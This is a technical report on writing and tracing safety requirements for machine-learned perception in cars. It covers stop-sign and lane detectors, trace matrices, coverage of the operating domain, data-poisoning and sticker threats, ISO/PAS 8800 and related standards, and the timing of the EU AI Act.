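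The bound seems too loose, because it applies to one stretch of 143 frames while the higher targets are per hour. An hour contains about 2,500 such stretches. At 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ each, the hourly probability would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, about 300 times the perception target.

Shahbeigi and colleagues treat fully systematic failures separately. A blind spot or a gap in the training data can make the detector fail every time, so developers have to remove the cause. The team must also go back through the safety process after any reproducible failure in validation. This rule is sensible but needs a limit, because a network that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same image, which makes every error on a stored test image reproducible. A detector with an accuracy of 0.889 would trigger the rule at once. The team could instead apply it to runs of errors longer than a stated length.

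The same difficulty arises in aviation. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) derives requirements for a system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs while an aircraft is taxiing. The system looks at 12 images and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least six. It is allowed to miss a sign in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. Treating the images as independent, Pai limits the chance of a miss in each image to 0.1, which gives a failure rate of about 0.5 in 10,000.

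Pai admits that the images are not independent, but argues that the assumption serves only to set the requirements and that testers must use realistic, correlated sequences. This approach works only if testers test whole approaches to a sign as well as single images. Suppose the detector misses 9.9% of images on most approaches but every image on one foggy approach in 1,000. Its average miss rate is just under 10%, but it fails five times as often as the target allows.

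Pai's target for whole approaches is demanding but testable, because about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure would establish it with 95% confidence. The equivalent test for the lane-centring car would take about 640 million hours without a failure, so the lane-centring team has to rely on a derivation. For that, it needs data on how long errors last. Runs of errors longer than 10, 20 and 50 frames happen often enough to measure, so the team could count them on recorded drives and use the counts to estimate how often a run would reach 94 or 143 frames.

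*The missing link* organises such a derivation more carefully. For each dangerous driving situation, the team identifies the patterns of errors over successive frames that would cause a crash. It then sets limits on how often the situation arises, how often the pattern occurs and how likely a crash is if both happen. It also keeps error rates separate for each condition that affects perception, so that a high error rate in fog, for example, isn't obscured by an overall average.

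### The other thresholds

The recall and precision thresholds together imply an accuracy above 0.905, so the separate requirement of 0.889 is redundant. Shahbeigi and colleagues derive both thresholds from the limits that at most 2.7% of results are wrong and at most 79.8% of frames have no detection. The second limit assumes that frames are independent, because 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The two limits would also allow a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.87, so the published thresholds must depend on another choice that the paper doesn't explain.

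The last requirement in the table applies a limit meant for the maximum error to an average. The paper limits the mean squared error to 0.66 m, the same number as its limit on lateral error. But mean squared error is in square metres, and 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, which is over the lateral limit. An average also hides short, large errors. If a detector is wrong by 2 metres in a tenth of its frames and by 10 centimetres in the rest, its mean squared error is only 0.41 square metres, so it passes, although a 2-metre error is enough to steer the car into the next lane.

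Some metrics fit the hazard better. *LSM* (2024), a safety metric for lane detection, counts a lateral error only if it lasts for a minimum distance. *EPSM* (2025), which builds on it, instead uses the mean error along the lane, so a large error over a short stretch could be averaged out. *Following the Flow* (2026), a paper on detecting small moving objects, reports the longest run of missed detections as a share of the time the object was present. The older detectors it tested often found an object in short bursts separated by long gaps, a pattern that accuracy scores don't show.

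A team that accepts a lower accuracy because of other safeguards should also check how well those safeguards work. One possible safeguard is a monitor that raises an alarm when the detector seems to be failing. *TRIM* (2026) tested such monitors on a different task, 3D object detection. The best one had a false-alarm rate of 0.759 when set to catch 95% of failures, and 0.239 when set to catch only 50%. A car that handed control back to the driver that often would be unusable.

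### A requirement against flipped labels

Hawkins and colleagues advise treating a security requirement as an ML safety requirement only if it affects how dangerous the model's output can be. Requirements that address poisoned labels (T-3) and stickers on a sign (T-1) qualify, because either attack can make the car enter a junction without stopping (H-1).

If flipped training labels made the detector miss every stop sign, its average accuracy would barely fall, and it could still pass a threshold of 0.889. R-2 would reveal the attack only if the contractor hadn't also flipped the test labels.

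The team therefore needs a requirement on the labels as well:

- R-3: among road photographs taken within 80 metres of a mapped stop sign, fewer than 1% shall have a wrong or missing stop-sign label, with 95% confidence.

To test R-3, people who don't work for the contractor could relabel 300 randomly chosen photographs. If they find no wrong labels, the requirement is met. The team should choose the photographs by location, because a stop sign mislabelled as a speed-limit sign won't appear in a search for stop-sign labels. Choosing by location also makes the check much smaller. If the contractor has flipped a quarter of the stop-sign labels, checking 11 photographs of stop signs gives a 95% chance of finding a flipped label. A random sample of all labelled objects, of which perhaps 3% are stop signs, would need about 400 objects.

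Honest mistakes complicate the check. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and gave the same label only 81% of the time on average. Stop signs should be much easier to label, but a contractor with an honest error rate of 0.5% would still fail the 300-photograph test almost four times in five. A larger sample that allows a few errors would be fairer. Settling disagreements by discussion may help too. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists agreed on labels through discussion instead of taking a majority vote.

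R-3 does not cover backdoors, which an attacker can plant without changing any label.

### A requirement against altered inputs

Average accuracy is also misleading when someone alters what the camera sees. In *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, Sato and Chen (2022) simulated 100 one-second drives with four lane detectors. In the attacked drives, the road ahead had a patch, 3.6 metres wide and 36 metres long, with a pattern designed to mislead the detector. They measured accuracy as the share of lane points within 20 pixels of their true position, and recorded how far the car strayed from the lane centre.

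| Detector | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, attacked | Furthest from centre, normal | Furthest from centre, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.21 m | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.18 m | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.20 m | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.21 m | 0.72 m |

An accuracy threshold of 0.889 on normal images would reject PolyLaneNet, which kept the car closest to the centre under attack, and accept LaneATT, with which the car strayed furthest. The comparison is only illustrative, because the York case defines accuracy differently and Sato and Chen tested only one kind of attack.

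Sato and Chen suggest that pursuing accuracy may have made detectors worse for driving, but their results on normal images point the other way. Accuracy had a strong negative correlation with distance from the centre (between −0.57 and −0.65), which means that higher accuracy went with smaller deviations. Their results under attack are better evidence against accuracy as a metric, because the correlation was weak or absent (between −0.27 and 0.08). They also propose a substitute for a full driving simulation that needs less computation and estimates how far one frame's detections would push the car off course. Under attack, this estimate's correlation with the distance strayed was at least 0.93 for every detector.

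For the stop-sign car, the team has to make R-1, the requirement about stickers, specific enough to test. The "failure probability" element doesn't fit, because nobody can say how often attackers will try or which stickers they will choose. The requirement can state what the attacker is able to do instead:

- R-1: for every sticker design that covers up to 10% of a stop sign's face, made by testers who have the detector's weights, the detector shall find the sign in time for the car to stop on at least 95% of daylight approaches, with 95% confidence.

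The requirement covers "every sticker design" because an attacker will use the best design available. Suppose the testers make 20 designs. The detector detects the sign on every approach with 19 of them, but misses it on nine approaches in ten with the last. Its average detection rate is 95.5%, so it would pass a requirement on the average, even though an attacker who found the last design would succeed 90% of the time.

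Sixty approaches per design with no misses would give the team the required confidence for that design. Testing all 20 designs takes 1,200 approaches, many of which could be simulated. The test record should also state how long the testers spent on the designs and which attack methods they used, because 20 designs made in an afternoon are much weaker evidence than 20 that took a month.

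## Checking that every hazard is covered by a requirement

Once the stop-sign team has written its requirements, a reviewer has to check their coverage by answering four questions:

1. Does each hazard and threat have a requirement?
2. Does each requirement trace to a hazard or threat?
3. Would meeting the requirements reduce the risk enough, and why?
4. Does evidence show that the system meets them throughout the ODD?

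Teams usually record the answers in a *trace matrix*, a table that links hazards and threats to requirements, and requirements to evidence. The example matrix below has one fault for each question.

| Hazard or threat | Requirement | Why it is enough | Evidence | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-6: a flood of false detections slows the car's response | none | – | – | no requirement |
| none | R-6: pre-processing rejects frames darker than a stated level | – | passed on a test bench | no hazard or threat |
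| H-2: the car brakes hard for no reason | R-4: the detector reports a stop sign in at most 1% of frames without one | "1% is a low rate" | 0.8% on recorded drives | weak reason |
| H-1: the car enters a junction without stopping | R-2: the detector finds stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres | the car can confirm a sign and stop within 80 metres | 96% in dry daylight | no evidence for rain, fog or night |

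Software can find the faults in the first two rows by looking for empty cells. The other two rows have no empty cells, so a person has to judge whether 1% is low enough and whether the ODD includes fog.

The team shouldn't delete R-6 just because it traces to nothing. The engineer who wrote it may have known that a failing sensor produces dark frames. If so, the team should add that failure as a cause of H-1. Following R-6 can also cause H-1, as in the HAZOP's example of a dark underpass.

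### Hundreds of requirements

A real matrix can have hundreds of rows. In *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements*, Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues (2025) used STPA to analyse flights by electric aircraft that take off and land vertically. They derived 432 requirements, then merged duplicates to leave 202. Each requirement's identifier includes the unsafe control action it traces to. For example, UCA(Ph2)-7.5.2-RQ.5 is the fifth requirement for unsafe control action 7.5.2 in the cruise phase.

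A merged requirement has to keep its links to every unsafe control action it addresses. One of the 202 requirements requires landing sites to confirm that the regulator has received their documents. It addresses three unsafe control actions: late approval of a flight, of an airspace structure and of a temporary airfield. If the matrix listed only the first, someone might delete the requirement after fixing flight approvals and leave the other two uncovered.

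Chen and colleagues also ranked the requirements. They multiplied the priority of the unsafe control action by a score based on the type of safeguard, gaps in existing regulation, cost and time. They then varied the experts' ratings by 10% in repeated simulations. This tests whether small disagreements would change the order, but it can't correct a mistake that the experts share. The formula can also give low priority to a serious unsafe control action. Air traffic control giving an outdated route in an emergency scored 140 for severity and impact, close to the highest published score of 160, but the experts' ranking reduced its combined score to 0.00, and its requirements got the lowest priority.

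A ranking like this can help a team schedule its work, but it doesn't establish that low-ranked items are covered. Chen and colleagues wrote requirements only for unsafe control actions in the top two of five priority bands. This is a reasonable way to start, but all 202 requirements could be perfectly linked while the unsafe control actions in the lower three bands had no requirements. The matrix should include those unsafe control actions as open rows.

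Trace links also go out of date. At a 2015 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science meetings, researchers reported a significant gap between the traceability that safety guidelines prescribe and what manufacturers deliver. One reason, according to *ReqToCode* (2026), is that most tools store links separately from the product, so a developer can delete the function that implements a requirement without triggering a warning. The paper also cites a study of 55 practitioners, which found that rapid development often breaks links that people maintain by hand.

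Machine learning makes this worse, because retraining can change every weight in the detector without changing any links. The team can reduce the problem by recording the versions of the weights and test images with each result. Software can then flag any result from an older detector.

Language models may save some of the work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool that uses them to complete an STPA and maintain its links, and reports high accuracy on existing analyses. An engineer would still have to check whether each linked requirement is strong enough.

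### Whether the requirements are enough

To answer the third question, the team needs a written argument that connects the requirement to the hazard. *From Failure to Alignment* uses a rule from the software researchers Zave and Jackson:

domain assumptions + specification → requirement

In this rule, the requirement is what people want to happen in the world, such as the car stopping at the line. The specification is what the machine must do, such as finding signs from 80 metres. The domain assumptions are conditions in the world that are assumed to hold whatever the machine does. If one of them is false, the car may fail to stop even though the detector meets its specification.

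Suppose a hedge hides a sign until the car is 40 metres away. At 70 km/h on packed snow, the car needs 63 metres to stop, so it will cross the line even if the detector finds the sign in the first frame that shows it. The detector can still meet R-2, because R-2 is an average over all signs. The argument for H-1 therefore assumes that every stop sign is visible from far enough away, and somebody has to check this against the roads in the ODD.

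Dick, Hull and Jackson (2017), in *Advanced Traceability*, use the term "rich traceability" for links that include the reasoning behind a design. Shahbeigi and colleagues give similar written justifications in the lane-centring case. In the justification for the accuracy threshold, for example, they calculate 0.973 but then accept 0.889. A reviewer who checked only that every link had a justification would have passed this one.

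### From three requirements to one score

Hawkins's stop-sign case for BSI traces the requirements from the car to the model and then to the training data. The labels below are new, except for R-2 and R-4.

| Level | Requirement | Traces to |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | R-2: finds stop signs on the car's path, in their correct location, in 95% of frames where one stands within 80 metres | missed signs |
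| Detector | R-4: reports a stop sign in at most 1% of frames without one | false signs |
| Detector | R-5: places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position | misplaced signs |
| Model | M-1: mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs | R-2, R-4, R-5 |
| Model | M-2: meets M-1 across the listed levels of six features, such as fog and glare | M-1, ODD |
| Data | D-1: images are representative of those from the car's camera | M-1, M-2 |
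| Data | D-2: images show only signs used on UK roads | M-1, M-2 |
| Data | D-3: each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | M-1, M-2 |
| Data | D-4: every sign type has the same number of images | M-1, M-2 |
| Data | D-5: images represent each viable combination of the six features | M-2 |

Every row has a link, so the matrix would pass the first two questions, but the third is harder to answer. Hawkins explains that R-2 depends on how many missed signs are acceptable per 1,000 miles, how many signs the car encounters, the frame rate and the stopping distance, but doesn't give the figures. Because R-2 averages over frames, a detector could meet it while missing one sign in twenty completely. If the car encountered 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles, such a detector would miss ten, and a reader can't tell whether that is acceptable.

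R-4 is much looser than it looks. Hawkins's sentence gives the figure as 99%, apparently meaning that the detector must report nothing in at least 99% of frames without a sign. At 30 frames a second, a 1% error rate allows one false stop sign about every three seconds, or 1,080 an hour. The requirement makes sense only if a later stage removes nearly all of them.

Suppose the object database accepts a sign only after five detections in a row. If false detections were independent, it would accept a false sign about once in 90,000 hours. But an advertising board that causes a false detection in one frame will probably cause another in the next. If each false detection has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the database would accept about 70 false signs an hour. The case for R-4 therefore depends on how long false detections last, which R-4 doesn't limit.

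M-1 replaces all three requirements with one score, mean average precision (mAP). To calculate average precision for one object type, testers plot precision against recall as they lower the confidence threshold, then measure the area under the curve. *EPSM* defines mAP as the mean of average precision over all object types. M-1 mentions only stop signs, so the mean should cover only that type. If a tester averaged over all 43 sign types in the data, a detector that missed every stop sign could still score 0.91 by averaging 0.93 on the others.

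Even when testers calculate it for stop signs alone, the score doesn't guarantee any of the three requirements. Each of these imaginary detectors passes M-1:

| Detector | Score | Requirement it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| finds 90% of signs, with no false detections | 0.90 | R-2, which requires 95% |
| finds 95% of signs, with one false detection in every 20 frames | 0.90 | R-4, by a factor of five |
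| finds every sign, with no false detections, but draws boxes whose sides are a quarter too short | 1.00 | R-5 |

The second row assumes a test set with one stop sign in every frame and false detections spread evenly across the confidence scores.

The third detector gets a perfect score because testers commonly count a box as correct if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5. This measure divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and here it is 0.56. If the car judges distance by the size of the sign, it would place a sign that is 80 metres away at 107 metres. Raising the threshold in M-1 from 0.90 to 0.99 would not catch this error.

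Hawkins recognises that M-1 needs a justification, but the one he proposes would show only that M-1 isn't too strict, by showing that a box poor enough to fail M-1 also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. The team needs to show that any detector that breaks the 1.2-metre limit also fails M-1.

R-5 would be very hard to meet at long range. A stop sign 80 metres away may be only 16 pixels wide, and an error of one pixel in its width moves the distance estimate by about 5 metres. The same one-pixel error shrinks to 1.2 metres only when the sign is about 40 metres away. R-5 doesn't state the distance at which it applies, so the designers can't tell whether they need a better camera or only have to refine the position estimate as the car approaches.

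Detection scores have similar problems in other driving tasks. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) notes that standard measures treat many kinds of error alike, although a box that leaves out the near side of an obstacle is particularly dangerous. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares mAP with a score that accounts for speed and other safety factors. The two scores followed a similar trend, but the safety score was much lower for one detector on a standard dataset.

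For the stop-sign car, the simplest solution is to drop the composite and test R-2, R-4 and R-5 separately. Developers can still use mAP to choose between candidate models.

### From the score to the photographs

M-2 requires the same score across six features: rain, fog and glare at four levels each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign at three levels each. These make 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Hawkins's dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 sign classes, or about 1,200 per class if the classes are equal in size. Even if every stop-sign image showed a different combination, more than 500 combinations would have no image.

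D-5 requires only "viable" combinations but doesn't define them. Excluding glare in the dark would remove 432 combinations and leave 1,296, still more than the number of images. It would also exclude glare from oncoming headlights, which drivers do encounter in the dark.

Hawkins describes an analysis of how the features are distributed, which found too few images with heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones. This check doesn't show whether the data meet D-5, because a dataset can contain many images of heavy rain and many of darkness without any that show both. The published table for these results contains no numbers.

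One image per combination would also be weak evidence. A tester would need about 60 independent images of each combination without a miss, as with the approaches for each sticker design in R-1. Covering all 1,728 combinations would take more than 100,000 photographs of stop signs alone.

The other data requirements have gaps too. The photographs come from Germany, so the team removed images of signs that UK roads don't use. This satisfies D-2, but it doesn't add any British signs missing from the German photographs, and D-4 requires equal numbers of every sign in the UK regulations. D-3 concerns the boxes, and none of the five requirements covers whether the labels are correct. Hawkins presents the requirements as examples and sets attacks aside, so a full project would need to add something like R-3, the limit on wrong stop-sign labels.

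### The haze limit

For the final tests, people outside the development team prepared a separate set of images, including difficult combinations such as fog with an obscured sign in low light. The published result covers haze, which stands in for fog, but none of the other five features. The chosen model scored at least 0.90 at haze levels up to 0.5. The target is a detector that spots signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver, but the case includes no measurements of drivers.

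A haze level of 0.5 means little to a car designer, who needs to know how far the driver can see. Suppose it means that fog removes half of the sign's contrast. By the usual meteorological definition of visibility, a sign 80 metres away loses half its contrast when visibility is about 350 metres, which is fairly light fog. When visibility is 100 metres, the same sign loses about 91% of its contrast, far beyond the level at which the model passed.

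M-2 includes "high" fog, so the detector probably doesn't meet M-2. ISO/PAS 8800, the standard that the case applies, requires the team to report such a limit to the designers of the whole car. Hawkins suggests renegotiating the detector's requirements so that it only has to work up to a certain level of fog.

The car's designers can then exclude thicker fog from the ODD, make the car stop wherever its map shows a stop sign, or slow the car down. If the slower car needs to detect signs only from 40 metres, fog causes the same loss of contrast at a visibility of about 170 metres, so the car could drive in fog twice as thick.

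All of these choices except relying on the map require the car to measure the fog. Pai makes the general point that the surrounding system has to ensure that a learned component receives only inputs from its intended range. The matrix would therefore need a new requirement that the car recognise fog beyond the detector's limit, linked to H-1 and tested separately. Without this requirement, the car will drive into thick fog even though the ODD excludes it.

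### Partial operational domains

The haze result applies only to some conditions, so the trace matrix must record which ones. In the lane-centring case, Shahbeigi and colleagues use *partial operational domains* (PODs), which are subsets of the ODD. The first POD might be a dry road in sunlight, and the second might be the same road in rain. The team links each requirement to the PODs in which it must hold, and adds PODs until together they cover the ODD.

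Attributes that seem irrelevant to the model stay in the record, marked as excluded, so that a reviewer can challenge the exclusion. For example, *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists extreme temperature among the factors that degrade a camera, although the case suggests that ambient temperature may not matter to lane detection. A team that had left temperature out without recording it would have no reason to reconsider it.

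Merging PODs can also hide gaps. Suppose testers have covered dry nights and rainy days. A merged record that lists "day, night" under light and "dry, rain" under weather appears to include rainy nights, which nobody has tested. The team should therefore keep the original PODs as well as the merged record.

*Situation coverage* is a way to generate PODs systematically. The team lists the factors that matter, gives each a few states, and makes a grid with one row for each combination. The position paper by Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues applies this to faults and disturbances that affect a car's camera, keeping the factors that change the brightness or position of pixels and leaving out those that only slow or drop frames. The stop-sign team would need to cover slow and dropped frames elsewhere, because a late detection can also cause H-1.

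The paper sorts 22 factors into five types and makes a grid for each:

| Type | Example | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between cameras | misaligned lens | 72 |
| Change over time | ageing electronics | 36 |
| Usage | scratched or dirty lens | 108 |
| Environment | low light | 12 |
| Interaction with the rest of the car | distortion by the windscreen | 24 |

Each row becomes a POD. The requirement specifies both the performance and the conditions. For example, the detector must find pedestrians in their correct position from 50 metres under all the conditions in a given row.

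The total is a manageable 252 rows because the grids combine factors only within each type. Combining them across types would give about 80.6 million rows. However, the smaller grids miss some important combinations. For example, a contaminated lens is a usage factor and a sensor saturated by bright light is an environment factor, so no row contains both. Every row could therefore pass even if none covered the stop-sign car's worst condition, low sun through a wet lens. The team should add such combinations by hand.

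The paper also removes rows that it considers contradictory, and the reasons need checking. The full usage grid would have 144 rows. Removing those in which an impact has hit the car but the camera hasn't moved leaves exactly 108, so this seems to be the only rule the researchers applied. But an impact can scratch a lens without moving the camera. The paper says that some factors "often" occur together, which isn't a reason to exclude the cases where they don't.

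The grid treats deliberate attacks as a single factor, either present or absent. This is too crude for stickers, so R-1, which states limits on what the attacker can do, has to remain a separate requirement.

A situation grid can also support calculations. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) uses one to build a probabilistic model of a ground vehicle, then checks the model against safety requirements from a hazard analysis.

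### Measuring coverage of the ODD

Once the team has listed the conditions, it can count how many its tests cover. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, do this for a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divide each variable, such as the difference in altitude, into ranges. They then remove combinations of ranges that can't lead to a collision and check which of the rest appear in the test data.

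Their data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 remaining combinations, or 2.62%. The researchers had not collected the data for coverage, so a low figure was likely. The list of missing combinations is more useful, because testers can turn it into new scenarios. Random driving would probably leave similar gaps, because most of it repeats ordinary conditions.

The count depends heavily on what the researchers removed. The full space had about 55 million combinations. They reduced it to 192,000 by ignoring the system's previous advice and assuming that the other aircraft flies level, so the 2.62% doesn't cover encounters in which it is climbing. They then removed encounters in which the two aircraft couldn't come close enough in the time left, which is sound because it follows from their speeds.

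They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This is harder to justify because it assumes that the system under test already works. The system gives pilots instructions, and a wrong one could turn such an encounter into a collision.

The stop-sign team could reduce its own count by testing pairs of conditions instead of full combinations. The six features in M-2 make 183 pairs, such as heavy rain with a damaged sign, and a single image covers 15 of them. This approach assumes that most failures need only a few conditions to coincide (*TestifAI*, 2026). Hawkins's example of fog, an obscured sign and low light involves three conditions, so the team might cover all 847 triples instead. With the method in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018), the team can set a minimum number of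 images for each pair or triple, so that a single lucky image isn't enough.

A coverage figure does not account for hazards missing from the list it is measured against. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) tested a system that finds railway tracks in images and measured 99.71% coverage of label pairs (712 of 714). The labels included sunny, rainy and cloudy weather but not fog. When they added synthetic fog to the test images, the overlap between the detected and true areas fell from 57.68% to 43.87%.

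They also tested a stop-sign recogniser on German traffic signs. It missed 3.33% of stop signs in the original images and 32.6% after they added synthetic snow. The original conditions didn't include snow, and neither do Hawkins's six features. A team could therefore test all 1,728 combinations successfully and still have no evidence about how a car performs in snow.

Sahu and Carlan then added a monitor that rejects unfamiliar images, and the miss rate on the remaining snowy images fell to 7.9%. They don't report how many images it rejected. A monitor that rejected nearly every snowy image would be of little use, because the car still has to stop at the sign.

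The number of combinations covered also gives no idea of how often the car will meet the missing ones. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose estimating the share of real operation that falls in conditions with too few examples. For conditions with no examples at all, they use a formula from statistics called the Good–Turing estimate:

share of operation in unseen conditions ≈ conditions seen exactly once ÷ total observations

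If the team recorded 1,200 approaches to stop signs and 180 combinations of conditions appeared exactly once, about 15% of future approaches would involve a combination missing from the recordings.

The estimate rises as the list of conditions gets finer. In data from wearable motion sensors, Pal and colleagues divided 14 activities into 78 conditions by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. With a still finer division, about 95% of operation fell in conditions with fewer than five examples. They found the same figure for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis and argue that this shows the method applies generally. The matching figures may show only that a small dataset divided finely enough leaves few examples in each group. They calculated these figures from observed frequencies, which give conditions missing from the data a probability of zero.

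The stop-sign team should therefore settle its list of conditions before calculating the share. Otherwise, it could improve the result by merging "light fog" with "heavy fog". It should also use images from ordinary driving (A-15), because D-4 makes rare signs as common as frequent ones in the training set. It should count approaches instead of frames, since 100 frames of one sign in the same fog are close to a single observation.

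## What standards and laws require the record to show

An assessor will compare the stop-sign team's trace matrix with several standards and perhaps with the law. A standard is voluntary, even where it uses the word "shall", unless a contract, an approval authority or the company's own claim of conformity makes it apply. A law binds the company in any case, but usually gives less detail about how to do the work.

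### How the car standards divide the work

Four standards apply to the stop-sign car. Each covers a different cause of H-1, in which the car enters a junction without stopping:

| Cause | Standard | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| a memory fault corrupts the image | ISO 26262 | the hazard's ASIL and the safety requirements that follow from it |
| low sun hides the sign | ISO 21448 | the triggering condition, and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |
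| someone puts stickers on the sign | ISO/SAE 21434 | the asset, the threat, its risk rating and the team's response |
| the training data had too few signs in low sun | ISO/PAS 8800 | a requirement on the model or its data, with a link and a justification |

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the newest of the four. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full International Standard. The document adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 to its functional insufficiencies, but leaves hazard analysis to the people responsible for the whole car. An assessor who receives only the detector team's ISO/PAS 8800 file may therefore find requirements but no analysis of H-1, and should ask for the vehicle-level documents too.

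Mickle and Nelson (2025) point out in a webinar, *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, that ISO/PAS 8800 covers only components that are AI models or contain them. The code that rejects dark frames works closely with the detector but neither is nor contains an AI model, so the team develops it under ISO 26262. If the supplier of the map of known stop signs uses machine learning to find the signs, ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't cover the development of that system because the system isn't part of the car. The car's makers still have to deal with its effect on the car.

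Cybersecurity is also outside the scope, but Mickle and Nelson list a defaced stop sign among the considerations for writing AI safety requirements. The sticker attack (T-1) therefore belongs in two files, with its risk rating in the ISO/SAE 21434 file and the sticker requirement (R-1) in the ISO/PAS 8800 file. The team should link the two entries, because otherwise each assessor may assume that the other has checked the attack.

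Cars are also subject to a binding security rule, UN Regulation No. 155, which the EU and many other countries apply when they approve new vehicles. It requires the manufacturer to run a cybersecurity management system and assess the risks to each vehicle type. Manufacturers commonly follow ISO/SAE 21434 to prepare for this, but the regulation doesn't require it.

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. ISO's March 2026 proposal, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, would begin a series of full International Standards. The team should record which edition it followed, because an assessor may be using a later one.

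### A link and a justification

ISO/PAS 8800's main rule for the trace matrix concerns refined requirements, which a team writes when it turns a general safety requirement into more specific ones. According to Hawkins, each refined requirement must do one of two things:

- trace to a safety requirement that the AI system received from outside, to an assumption or to a critical scenario
- address and trace to a possible cause of a functional insufficiency or triggering condition

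M-1, the detector's minimum score, takes the first route because it traces to R-2, R-4 and R-5. For an example of the second route, take the HAZOP's concern that the labelling contractor may skip photographs of half-covered signs. The chain would be:

contractor skips the photographs → the detector shall find half-covered signs at a stated rate → the training set shall contain a stated number of them

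A separate rule covers the last step and says that data requirements must trace to AI safety requirements. The data requirements must also address dataset weaknesses that could lead to a breach of the safety requirements, and specify countermeasures. Mickle and Nelson add that the team must be able to update the data requirements when the car, the AI system or its input space changes.

The team also has to justify each refined requirement by arguing that it is reasonable for achieving the higher requirement or for preventing or reducing the insufficiency. M-1 fails this test because a detector can get a perfect score and still break R-5. An assessor can test any justification the same way, by trying to think of a component that meets the lower requirement but breaks the higher one.

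The trace rule requires every requirement to have a reason, but a record can satisfy it and still include a known weakness that no requirement addresses. ISO/PAS 8800 covers that gap with a separate objective that the set of AI safety requirements be complete, consistent and sufficient.

Requirements that contain probabilities need particular care. Mickle and Nelson give the example of a network whose probability of missing a nearby pedestrian in two consecutive frames must be below one in a million per hour. They refine this target into two requirements because the inputs may be too varied for a team to calculate the probability. The first is that no such miss occurs over a stated number of driving hours, and the second is evidence that the pedestrians were diverse enough.

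Meeting the first requirement alone would take about three million hours without a miss to support the target with 95% confidence. A thousand cars could do this in 3,000 hours each, but the team would arguably have to start again after retraining. Most teams will have to rely heavily on the second requirement, which leaves the assessor to judge what "diverse enough" means.

### Other sectors

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), offers guidance for any industry. It is a technical report, so it describes methods without setting requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. It also sorts AI technology into classes by how well existing safety standards fit it. In the first class, a team can apply the existing standard directly.

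TR 5469 has a section on process FMEA for training, which examines what can go wrong at each step of making the model. The stop-sign team's FMEA started from the finished detector's errors, so a process FMEA would give the team another opportunity to find the skipped photographs.

The successor, TS 22440, will have three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. Teams will have to use it alongside the safety standards for their own industry, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a notice about part 1 from the German standards body DIN. ISO and IEC registered part 1 as a project in May 2024. The comment period for the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Committee drafts can still change, so a team should check the stage of each part before promising conformity.

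EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published a concept paper in 2024 with guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. To follow it, an applicant must provide "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the data, the training process and the trained model. Because the paper is guidance, applicants can propose other ways to show that a system is safe.

Medical device manufacturers usually follow ISO 14971, which requires a risk-management file that traces each hazard to its risk analysis, the evaluation of that risk, the safeguards with proof that they work, and the risk that remains. For a model that looks for skin cancer in photographs, one hazard is that a patient delays treatment after a false all-clear. The file might link that hazard to a maximum miss rate for each skin tone, and then to test results for each. ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to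 check whether safeguards create new hazards, as when an antivirus scan blanked a monitor during a heart procedure. AAMI TIR34971, a companion guide from 2023, applies the process to machine learning but adds no binding requirements.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act is binding, but its main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The date depends on where the Act lists the product:

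| Safety component | How the high-risk duties reach it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI that manages road traffic (Annex III) | directly | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a surgical robot (Annex I, Section A) | directly | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in a factory machine (Annex I, Section B) | through the machinery regulation | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in an aircraft (Annex I, Section B) | through aviation rules | none set |
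| stop-sign detector in a car (Annex I, Section B) | through vehicle-approval rules | none set |

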